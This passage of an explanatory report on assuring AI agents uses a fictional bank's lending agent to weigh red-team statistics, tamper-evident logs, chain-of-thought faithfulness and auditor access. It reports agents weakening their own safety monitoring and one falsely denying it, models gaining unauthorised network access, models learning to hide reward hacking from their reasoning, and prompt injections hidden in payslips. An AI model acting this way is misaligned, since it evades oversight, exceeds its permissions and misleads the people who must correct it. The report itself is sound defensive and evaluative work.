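The omission soon mattered outside the industry. In April, two US House committees began investigating Airbnb and Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, over their use of Chinese models. They asked both companies how they had chosen the models and what contact they had had with the Chinese developers (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). By November, Cursor was considering dropping Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*).

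An AI-SBOM with Friedman and Leiserson's core entries would have required Cursor to name Kimi K2.5 as the model's ancestor and Moonshot as its original developer, or to admit that it was withholding their names. Either would have alerted a careful customer. But Cursor left this fact out of its blog post and could have left it out of a signed inventory too. Customers learned about the base model because some users noticed traces of it, which amounts to an informal lineage test.

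Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. VentureBeat argued, partly on these grounds, that the base matters less than people might think. That may be right about how well Composer 2 writes code, but nobody can tell from the share of computing power whether a backdoor in the base survived Cursor's training.

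Customers wouldn't have learned much about the base model's training data from its name, either. Xu and colleagues examined a later model in the same family, Kimi K2.7 Code, and its disclosure score didn't rise when they looked beyond the model card.

### A trial of response times

Friedman and Leiserson expect an AI-SBOM to help organisations understand new risks and respond to them quickly, but they don't claim that it makes a system much safer by itself. A trial could directly measure whether it helps in these ways.

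An industry body might recruit 60 companies that use AI in several products and divide them at random into three groups. One would carry on as before, another would build inventories with the core entries, and the third would use the full G7 list. Six months later, the organisers would announce a serious flaw in a particular base model, having checked beforehand which products contained that model. They would measure how long each company took to identify its affected products, and count the products it missed or wrongly included.

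If the companies without inventories found the right answer in an afternoon by asking their engineers, the supply-chain view would be much less convincing. If the core worked as well as the full list, Friedman and Leiserson would be right about length, at least for emergencies. The organisers could also ask some suppliers to misreport their base model, to see whether signatures, contracts or lineage tests exposed it.

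A real flaw would be a better test than an exercise, because suppliers would have to answer hundreds of worried customers at once. Companies could prepare by agreeing now to record when they hear of the next flaw and when they finish their search. The random groups would still matter, because companies that choose to keep inventories are probably better organised than the rest and might respond faster even without them.

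## What does a clean red-team result show?

The bank's safety case also relies on the red team's last test of version 3.6.2, in which none of 400 attacks led to a payout. A director could easily mistake that result for proof that the agent is safe.

### The 3/n rule

A run of clean trials can put a ceiling on an agent's failure rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero. If an agent fails in a share *p* of cases, it passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The ceiling is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. If the true rate were higher, *n* trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. With more than about 30 trials, the ceiling is close to 3/*n*.

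Suppose the bank picks 300 of last month's applications at random and finds that the agent handled all of them correctly. The ceiling is 3/300, or 1%, so the agent could still be getting up to 500 of its 50,000 monthly applications wrong. The bank would need 15,000 clean trials to lower the ceiling to one in 5,000, the rate in its safety case.

The rule works only if the trials are a random sample of the cases the claim covers, if one trial's result doesn't affect or predict another's, and if the system stays the same. A sample of ordinary applications can meet these conditions, but a red-team exercise hardly ever does.

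### Many trials, few different attacks

The bank's testers used 20 applications, each in two wordings, and ran each version ten times. If all 400 runs were independent, the ceiling would be 0.75%. If the ten runs of each version always gave the same result, there were effectively only 40 trials, and the ceiling is about 7%. All 40 versions hide text in a payslip, so they provide very little evidence about other kinds of attack.

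Even in a larger test, a clean result covers only the kinds of attack tried. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes prompt-injection tests of the company's open-weight model, Beam, and ten competitors. Each model faced 949 attacks in one test and 560 in another. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resisted every one, which would give upper limits on its failure rate of about 0.3% and 0.5%. But every attack used the same template, and the company cautions that 0.00% is "not a zero failure rate against other attacks or environments".

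Automated attack tools can also repeat similar attacks without anyone noticing. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two attack tools on the same small model. One succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and the other on 33.39%. The researchers then trained one version of the model to resist each tool's successful attacks and tested each version with three new attacks. At worst, the version trained against the more successful tool failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the other version failed on 11.

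Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose tasks they knew were vulnerable. But *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports the same pattern in three of the researchers' four set-ups. Zorz and colleagues think both tools mostly reworded a few strategies, so thousands of successes covered only a few weaknesses. A red-team pack should therefore give the number of different kinds of attack as well as the number of attempts.

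Results can also cluster by scenario. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The actual rate is lower probably because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. Making 100 attempts at one scenario therefore can't replace making one attempt at each of 100 scenarios.

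### Attackers who adapt

Real attackers adapt their attacks after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters with 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model do something its developer has forbidden. The defences' inventors had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and the success rate against one rose from 2% to 96%.

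In a contest with more than 500 human attackers, the participants collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while an automated attacker broke 69% of them.

By July 2026, an automated attacker had outperformed people in at least one test. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that people found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 13% of scenarios, compared with 84% for the company's automated attacker, GPT-Red. An automated attacker can make far more attempts than a person, which may explain part of the gap. A company relying only on the human testers would have recorded a clean result for 87% of the scenarios, even though most of those scenarios were vulnerable.

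OpenAI used GPT-Red to train its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts at one kind of prompt injection. This is progress, and OpenAI measured it in settings that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. But GPT-5.6 Sol had been trained against GPT-Red, so the figure is weaker evidence of how it would do against a different attacker.

The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark to record any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, a buyer who had consulted all the other known benchmarks would have seen no successful attacks on the model.

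One AI assistant withstood 6,000 attempted attacks, so the 3/*n* rule would put its failure rate below one in 2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. A clean result no longer applies once the system changes, as happened to the bank's result with version 3.7.0.

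### Two public competitions

Competitions give the best picture of what many motivated attackers can do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with sponsors including UK AISI. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as finance and healthcare. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour the organisers targeted.

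The organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks worked on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 attempts, most models had failed on nearly all the behaviours.

A later competition used only prompt injection, and attackers also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

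Even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios, and for every model the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, a team that stopped after 100 attempts would get a clean result about 61% of the time.

The choice of attacks mattered just as much. Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.5. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. Testing Opus 4.5 with only the Qwen attacks would have made it look secure, although people had broken it in a third of the scenarios.

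These rates don't predict how often real attacks will succeed. The competitors could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and few real attackers would have that information. They also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so some got more attention than others. Developers have since released stronger models.

### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing and measure it accurately. Buyers who want to know which of two systems is safer therefore can't rely on a lower rate alone.

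One study compared two ways of jailbreaking a Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, it generated 392 responses to each harmful request and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful. For the second, it generated only one response to each request. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the extra tries alone could explain the first method's higher success rate.

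Inaccurate grading can also create a difference where none exists. If *a* is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average:

Measured rate = *a* × share of successes the grader recognises + (1 − *a*) × share of failures it wrongly counts as successes

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that attackers break 50% of the time, and a grader that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates could still be 46% and 60% if the grader recognised 76% of successful attacks and counted 16% of failed ones as successes on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second.

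Successful attacks that the grader misses matter most for a clean result. If the grader misses a quarter of them, the upper bound on the attack success rate after 300 clean trials rises from 1% to about 1.3%. This is less of a concern for the bank, because a program checks whether money moved.

Rankings can also depend on the type of test. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested one group of models with single messages and with longer conversations. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports that the models ranked differently when Cisco took both tests into account.

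### Reassurance or fault-finding

Critics argue that red-teaming is too vague to reassure anyone. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed research and industry practice and found that people disagreed about what the term meant and what role it could play in regulation. They thought red-teaming could be useful, but warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects that testers focus on technical flaws in models, whereas red-teaming in the military and cybersecurity examines whole plans and systems.

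Some of this criticism is out of date, since testers now have reporting checklists and manuals. But developers still don't report the same things. VentureBeat compared what four of them had published about prompt injection by spring 2026. Anthropic gave success rates after different numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google had published no such test for its Gemini 3 models.

Testers can reply that red-teaming was never mainly meant to reassure. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists the discovery of new risks and gaps in safeguards among the benefits of red-teaming, although it also lists public trust. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current methods and recommends imitating real attacks on complete systems.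 The bank's own exercise found a serious flaw, and that finding is valid under any definition of red-teaming.

Testers can also compare systems if they keep the conditions fixed. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed by a factor of more than 100. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

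The cost of finding a successful attack is more informative than "no successful attacks", because a reader can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. If a reusable trick against the lending agent cost €14,000 to find, an attacker would recover that cost after seven fraudulent loans of €2,000 each.

Red-teaming is also a good way to test whether a fix works. Reflection AI ran its prompt-injection tests with and without a short instruction telling the agent to ignore orders in the material it reads. The instruction cut Beam's failure rate from 3.1% to 0.3% in one test and from 3.6% to zero in the other, with little effect on ordinary tasks. Because nothing else changed, the instruction almost certainly caused the improvement.

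But that test used one fixed attack. Gray Swan also tested Beam, in different agent software, with an automated attacker that adapted and made up to 200 attempts per scenario. The attacker's prompt injections rarely worked, but Reflection AI acknowledges that a persistent search could still find a successful attack in most scenarios.

### What a board could approve

After the September tests, the bank's directors shouldn't approve the statement "The lending agent is secure against prompt injection", or even "Fewer than 1% of attacks will succeed". The strongest wording that the evidence supports is something like this:

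In September 2026, three testers who had not built lending agent 3.6.2 spent three days trying to make it pay out loans without an income check. In the final retest, they made 400 attempts, using text hidden in the payslips of 20 applications. None led to a payout, but the agent skipped the check 21 times, and the payment system blocked the payout each time. The testers did not try photographed payslips, other languages or bank statements. The result does not show how often other attacks would succeed.

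To support a stronger statement, the bank could first preregister its next exercise. Before testing, the red team would give an auditor a plan that sets out the types of attack, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and when testing will stop. Otherwise, the team could dismiss a bad result as practice, or keep testing until it got a clean run. The plan should leave the testers free to adapt their attacks.

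*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes a small experiment to reproduce an earlier finding that automated attackers lose variety during training. The criterion for a loss of variety was also set in advance.

A second team should then repeat the exercise without seeing the first team's attacks. If both teams find weaknesses, the overlap gives a rough idea of how many remain. Suppose one team finds ten, the other finds eight, and five of these are the same. If the teams searched independently and every weakness was equally easy to find, the estimated total is 10 × 8 ÷ 5 = 16. The teams have found 13 between them, so about three are left. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the same easy ones.

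The most useful check would compare the red team's predictions with what happens in use. In the September retest, the agent skipped the income check in about 5% of attacks. If the bank expects one applicant in 1,000 to hide text in a payslip, it should predict about 50 such applications a month and two or three blocked payouts. If the payment system blocks 30, staff can read the payslips to see whether more applicants are attacking than expected or their attacks succeed more often than the testers' did.

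A month with no blocked payouts would be harder to interpret, because there may have been no attacks. One bank would need to compare predicted and observed rates for years to learn much about how well red-team results predict failures in use. Companies would learn this sooner if many of them published both rates.

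## Can a decision log be complete, unaltered and explanatory?

The bank can compare predicted and actual blocked payouts only if its decision log is accurate. A log can be wrong because somebody changed it, an event was never recorded, or its explanation of why the agent acted is false. Cryptography handles changes well and engineering can handle most missing entries, but neither can ensure that a model's explanation is true.

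### Chaining the entries

Nian and colleagues require protection against undetected changes before an audit, and the usual method is a hash chain. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is a public hash function such as SHA-256, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose the bank logs three applications, and an employee later changes the second loan from €1,900 to €900 to make a friend's debt look smaller. The hashes here are invented and shortened.

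| Entry | Record | Hash stored at the time | Hash an auditor computes after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application 20611: paid €1,200 | 7a1f... | 7a1f... |
| 2 | Application 20612: paid €1,900, now altered to €900 | c03e... | e94d... |
| 3 | Application 20613: refused | 58b2... | b6c8... |

The check fails at entry 2. If the employee replaces the stored hash there with e94d, the check fails at entry 3 instead, because 58b2 depends on the old value. If the employee replaces 58b2 too, the whole chain verifies and the €1,900 has disappeared.

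Anyone who can write to the entire log can do this, because computing the hashes requires no secret. If every application produced seven entries, as the one refused on 14 March did, the bank would log 350,000 a month. At 48 microseconds an entry, the speed of one recent prototype, rewriting a month's entries would take only about 17 seconds.

In *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs* (1997), Bellare and Yee proposed protecting entries with a secret key that changes at regular intervals. The software derives each new key from the last and then erases the old one, so an intruder who breaks in on Friday can't forge Thursday's entries. In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey combined changing keys with a hash chain to protect logs on machines that an attacker might take over. However, someone has to keep the first key to check the log, and if the bank keeps it, a regulator still has to trust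 the bank.

Outside anchoring removes this problem. At noon, the bank sends its latest hash, 58b2, to its supervisor. A rewritten chain would end in b6c8, and the supervisor would see the mismatch. The hash is only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the loans. But anchoring protects only the entries logged by noon. Someone could still rewrite the afternoon's entries before the next anchor, or log false entries to begin with.

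### Proving one entry among a million

If an applicant disputes a refusal, the bank may want to show an auditor that the entry for that decision belongs to the log it anchored. With a plain hash chain, the auditor would need every later entry up to the anchor, including other people's applications.

A Merkle tree avoids this. For eight entries, the software hashes each one, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs, giving four hashes, then two, then a single "root", which the bank anchors. To prove that entry 3 is in the tree, the bank supplies the entry and three hashes: the one for entry 4, the one covering entries 1 and 2, and the one covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines them in order and checks that the result matches the anchored root.

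Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a proof for one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach adapted the idea to growing logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). Their tree can also prove that today's log extends yesterday's without altering it. They estimated that proving one event was in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, compared with 3 kilobytes with their prototype.

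### Agent Flight Recorder

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) combine these techniques for AI agents. Their prototype chains the log entries, builds a Merkle tree for every 100 entries, links each tree's root to the one before, and publishes the linked root on a blockchain. They tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions and recorded how often each layer of protection detected the change.

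| Change | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show different people different versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later hash depended on it. It also can't reveal that a second version of the log exists, since each version is internally consistent. All of this follows from the mathematics, so the test mainly shows that the software works as designed.

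The full system took a median of 48 microseconds per event. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. At the lower price, the bank would pay about $8 a month.

The bank probably doesn't need to anchor its log to a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that parties who already agree on an auditor may do better with an ordinary timestamping service. A blockchain is useful when the parties have no neutral third party in common, as might happen if the bank got into a dispute with the firm that checks incomes for it. Even then, the bank has to keep the entries themselves, because without them the anchor proves only that a log once existed.

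### Drafts, not standards

Two companies could each keep an excellent decision log and still be unable to read each other's. Several people have proposed common formats to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. None of these proposals is a standard. They are drafts, which individuals can submit and which lapse after six months unless their authors update them. The IETF asks people to cite drafts only as work in progress.

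*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format for recording a whole session, including its messages, tool calls, results, system events and the model's written reasoning. The first version lapsed on 29 August, and its replacement is dated 31 August.

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes a smaller record, a signed receipt for each decision about a tool call. The receipt contains the tool, the time and the verdict (allow, deny, limit the rate or wait for a person's approval). It can also include a hash of the policy and a link to the previous receipt.

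A signature shows only who made a statement, so Farley sets conditions for treating a statement as independent evidence. If the bank's receipt includes a statement that the credit bureau verified an income, the bureau itself must have signed that statement. The reader must also get the bureau's key from somewhere other than the receipt and know that the bank doesn't control the key.

*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) argues for recording decisions instead of actions. A log of actions omits a payout that the bank allowed but never made, because there was no action to record.

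The work is at an early stage. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for a meeting on the subject, set aside 45 minutes to discuss a proposed charter. The bank could borrow field names from these drafts, but it would be wrong to tell a customer that its logs meet an IETF standard.

### Entries that nobody wrote

Even a perfect hash chain can't reveal an action that bypassed the recorder, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not one of their goals.

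Entries can also go missing without an attack or a crash. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system that puts a policy check and a separate executor between an agent and the computer it controls. When the test cases ran one at a time, the log contained every step. It lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Some of the surviving lines were damaged, and the software that read the log skipped damaged lines without reporting them.

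The fix made each program lock the file, write its record in one go and wait until the record was on disk. After that, the log lost nothing in five repetitions with up to eight writers, although each write took about 4.5 times as long. The bank's agent, gateway and case system all produce entries, so the bank would learn very little about this risk by testing one application at a time.

Best-effort logging, in which the agent acts and a background program writes the entry when it can, is common because it never delays the agent, but it can silently lose entries. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, cites a gateway for language models whose operators found that their first background queue had lost audit data in production without warning. Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine, discards its oldest waiting log entries when its buffer is full.

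### Refusing to act without a record

Any decision log design must choose between speed and certainty that each record is saved, as Beshane (2026) explains in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*. When a program writes a record, the computer normally holds it in memory for a moment before saving it to disk. If the agent gets permission to act during that moment and the machine crashes, the action may go ahead even though the record is lost. The only way to rule this out is to wait until the record is on disk before letting the agent act.

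Beshane measured how much waiting for the disk slows logging, using one Apple computer with four programs making requests. Signing a record and leaving it in memory took a median of 0.14 milliseconds, compared with 16 milliseconds when the software waited for the disk. Waiting cut throughput from about 27,000 requests a second to 242. The software returns a signed receipt that states whether the record is only in memory or has been written to disk, so nobody can mistake one for the other. Beshane has reason to insist on this distinction, because an earlier paper on the same system reported performance that the released software didn't reproduce.

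Shaw tested whether the strict approach still works during failures, using a system called Oathpost. The agent requests permission from Oathpost for each tool call. Oathpost checks the policy, adds the decision to a hash chain, and answers only after the database confirms that it has saved the entry. If Oathpost can't save the entry, it returns an error, and an agent configured to "fail closed" doesn't make the call.

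Shaw ran the system 70 times, with and without faults. The 13 kinds of fault included crashed databases, broken network connections and full disks. A separate program recorded the system's answers and compared them with the log afterwards. All 125,112 decisions that the system returned appeared in the log exactly once.

The result is more convincing because Shaw also tested a deliberately weakened version, in which the database confirmed entries before saving them. Shaw crashed it five times and lost seven decisions, at least one in each run. Every hash chain still verified, because the lost entries were the newest and losing them only shortened the chain.

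Zero losses in five crashes is weak statistical evidence. By the formula behind the 3/*n* rule, it is consistent with losses in up to 45% of such crashes. Shaw doesn't rely on this count, and the order of the steps is a better argument, because the software has no answer to send until the database has confirmed the entry. The tests all ran on one laptop and didn't include a power cut or a dishonest administrator. Shaw wrote both the system and the program that checked it.

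The delay would hardly affect the bank. Oathpost took a median of 28 milliseconds per decision under light load and could sustain about 58 decisions a second for one customer. With three tool calls per application, the lending agent would need fewer than one decision a second, even if all the work fell within office hours.

The larger drawback is that Oathpost refuses requests when its database is down. In a 75-second run with the database down for 20 seconds, it refused about a quarter of all requests. A loan applicant can wait an hour while engineers repair a log, but an agent that passes on hospital alarms probably shouldn't stop because its log is full. In such cases, Oathpost can let the call proceed and save a marker on the agent's side to show that the call ran without a decision. This is the default, so customers get the strict guarantee only if they change the setting.

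The bank could divide its actions the same way. Payouts and refusals would wait for the log, while reading a form could go ahead with a marker.

Even a complete log of decisions can differ from what happened. In Shaw's tests, 287 decisions entered the log but never reached the program that had requested them. Another 4,548 arrived after a two-second limit, when an agent that strictly enforced the limit would have given up. The bank could therefore find an approved payout in its log that it never made. Shaw also assumes that every call goes through the checkpoint, which the bank can't confirm from the log alone. It needs a count from another source, such as the payment ledger or the credit bureau's bill.

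### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Even a complete, unaltered log would still contain the model's explanation for the March refusal, "Existing debts are too high", which led the bank to look for the cause in the wrong place.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can omit things that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, and picked out the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In another experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in how their answers were scored. In most of the test environments, their reasoning mentioned this less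 than 2% of the time.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The researchers estimated the rate of this after-the-fact justification at 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

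The loan test in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, where the model attributed its decision to a credit score that had not changed, is closest to the bank's case. The 2025 models are now old and the rates depend heavily on the test, so none of these figures can serve as an estimate for the lending agent, but they do show that the bank can't assume the agent's stated reasoning gives the real reasons for its decisions.

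Written reasoning can still be very useful for catching misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitoring model caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues argue that a model often has to write down its steps to do a hard task, so a monitor can read them.

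These findings are compatible. The bank has a strong reason to investigate if the agent writes that it will skip the bureau report because nobody checks, but it learns much less when the agent writes nothing suspicious.

Training can easily destroy this advantage. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. The bank should therefore never reward or penalise its model for the content of its reasoning.

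Log designers disagree about whether to keep this text. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, may contain private or proprietary material, and may be barred from customers' logs by the provider's contract. Birkholz and colleagues include it but warn that it may diverge from the reasoning that actually produced an action. The contract is less of an obstacle for a bank that runs its own model. It makes sense to keep the text, labelled as model-generated.

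### What a log may assert about "why"

Some statements about causes can be made without knowing how the model works internally. The table shows this for the refusal on 14 March, when the agent gave the calculator an income of €1,240 instead of €2,140.

| Statement | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| The agent refused after the calculator returned 37.9%. | The content and order of the entries |
| Rule 5.2 caused the refusal. | Software that enforces the rule whatever the model decides |
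| The model gave existing debts as its reason. | The generated text |
| With the correct income, this version would have approved the loan. | Repeated runs in which only the income changes |
| The agent refused because it believed the debts were too high. | Nothing in the log |

The bank can make the first and third statements straight away, but not the second, because in March the agent itself applied the 35% limit and could have ignored it.

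The fourth requires an experiment. Engineers could run the application 50 times with each income, using the saved model, prompt and settings. If the agent refused every time at €1,240 and approved 48 times at €2,140, the wrong income almost certainly caused the refusal. That result belongs in the log as a later entry, with its own date and author, because it describes how the version behaves, not what anyone observed on the day of the decision.

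This kind of answer is usually more useful to an applicant anyway. An applicant who is told "We used the wrong income, and with the right one you would probably have got the loan" has something to act on.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that the agents might only have pursued their tasks too persistently, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

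An agent's motive matters little for the design of a log, because any agent with permission to change the settings can leave a gap, whether it is hostile or only trying to finish its task. Any explanation the agent gives for the gap is generated text, like the rest of its output.

Jing assumes that the agent may be the attacker and keeps the policy, the program that enforces it and the log where the agent can't write to them. The lending agent should therefore have an account that can submit entries but can't edit them, delete them or switch logging off. The gateway and payment system should write their own entries under separate accounts. Any change to the logging should require a person's approval and trigger an alert to someone outside the lending team.

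### Tests for each doubt

The bank could test its protection against changes by asking an administrator with full access to alter ten entries over a month. An outside auditor, who has only the anchored hashes and a copy of the log, would then try to find the altered entries. If the auditor missed changes made between anchors, the bank would know to anchor hashes more often.

To test for missing entries, engineers could submit 1,000 test applications on a busy day and crash the database halfway through. They would count the actions recorded in the payment system and at the credit bureau, then look for each one in the log. They should also try every route the agent could take to bypass the gateway. A log that lost nothing on a quiet day might do much worse in this test, as Jing's did.

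Testing whether a log explains anything is harder, and the best method is probably a blind reconstruction exercise. One team would prepare 60 runs, most with a planted fault such as a misread payslip, an outdated policy or another customer's bureau file. Investigators who didn't know the faults would use only the logs to name the cause of each outcome and predict whether correcting it would change the decision. The first team would then check the predictions by rerunning the cases with those corrections.

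Bindschaedler and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, planting failures in simulated runs and then searching the logs for the relevant policy check. A search of their structured fields returned only the correct entry, while a text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. But they wrote both the failures and the searches, and acknowledge that independent investigators working on real incidents would be a better test.

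In the bank's exercise, half of the investigators could also receive the model's written reasoning. Finding more of the causes than the other half would justify keeping the reasoning in the log, but if they found fewer, the bank should withhold it from the staff who handle complaints. Some of the runs should contain no fault, because people who expect to find a cause usually find one.

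## How much should be kept, and who should see it?

The log entries needed to explain the March refusal also contain the applicant's income and debts, and link to a stored copy of her payslip. Some people want the bank to keep all of this and let outside assessors read it, because nobody knows in advance which field will matter. Others favour restraint, arguing that every copy can leak and that the bank will never need most of what it keeps.

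A recent discovery at Anthropic supports keeping full records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

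The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result would be more convincing if someone outside the company had checked a sample of Claude's reviews.

If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs, those of the January incident would have been gone by August. Sharing records with an outsider also helped even before the outsider read them, because someone at Anthropic had to work out which records existed.

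### What each kind of access reveals

Outside access can range from reading a web page to working in the developer's office. The table shows what an assessor could learn about the fictional bank's lending agent at each level of access.

| Access | What the assessor could find | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | The bank attacked version 3.6.2, and no attack led to a payout | The number and kinds of attack |
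| Redacted report | There were 400 attempts, all using text hidden in payslips | Whatever the bank blacked out, perhaps the 21 skipped income checks |
| Full report | The 21 skipped checks, and the list of things nobody tested | Whether the figures match the test runs |
| Raw records | Miscounted runs, and the wrong income in the March refusal | Weaknesses that no test or applicant has triggered |
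| The working agent | Whether a photographed payslip fools it | Who knew about a weakness, and what they did |
| Staff interviews | An engineer gave the agent a database password, so some queries bypass the gateway | Anything staff don't know or won't reveal |

These levels aren't strictly ranked. Interviews can reveal a missing log that an assessor wouldn't discover by reading the records, but staff may misremember events, so the assessor needs both.

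Access to the model alone may not be enough either. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that an evaluator who tests only the model can miss the effect of the software around it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). With the lending agent, for example, the payment system stopped mistakes that the model kept making.

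Assessors with access to working systems have found problems that a company's documents might not have revealed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR hasn't verified this.

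More detailed access can also expose small errors in a summary. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report, partly from a staff survey, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), which also received non-public material, found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

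### METR's review of the misalignment claim

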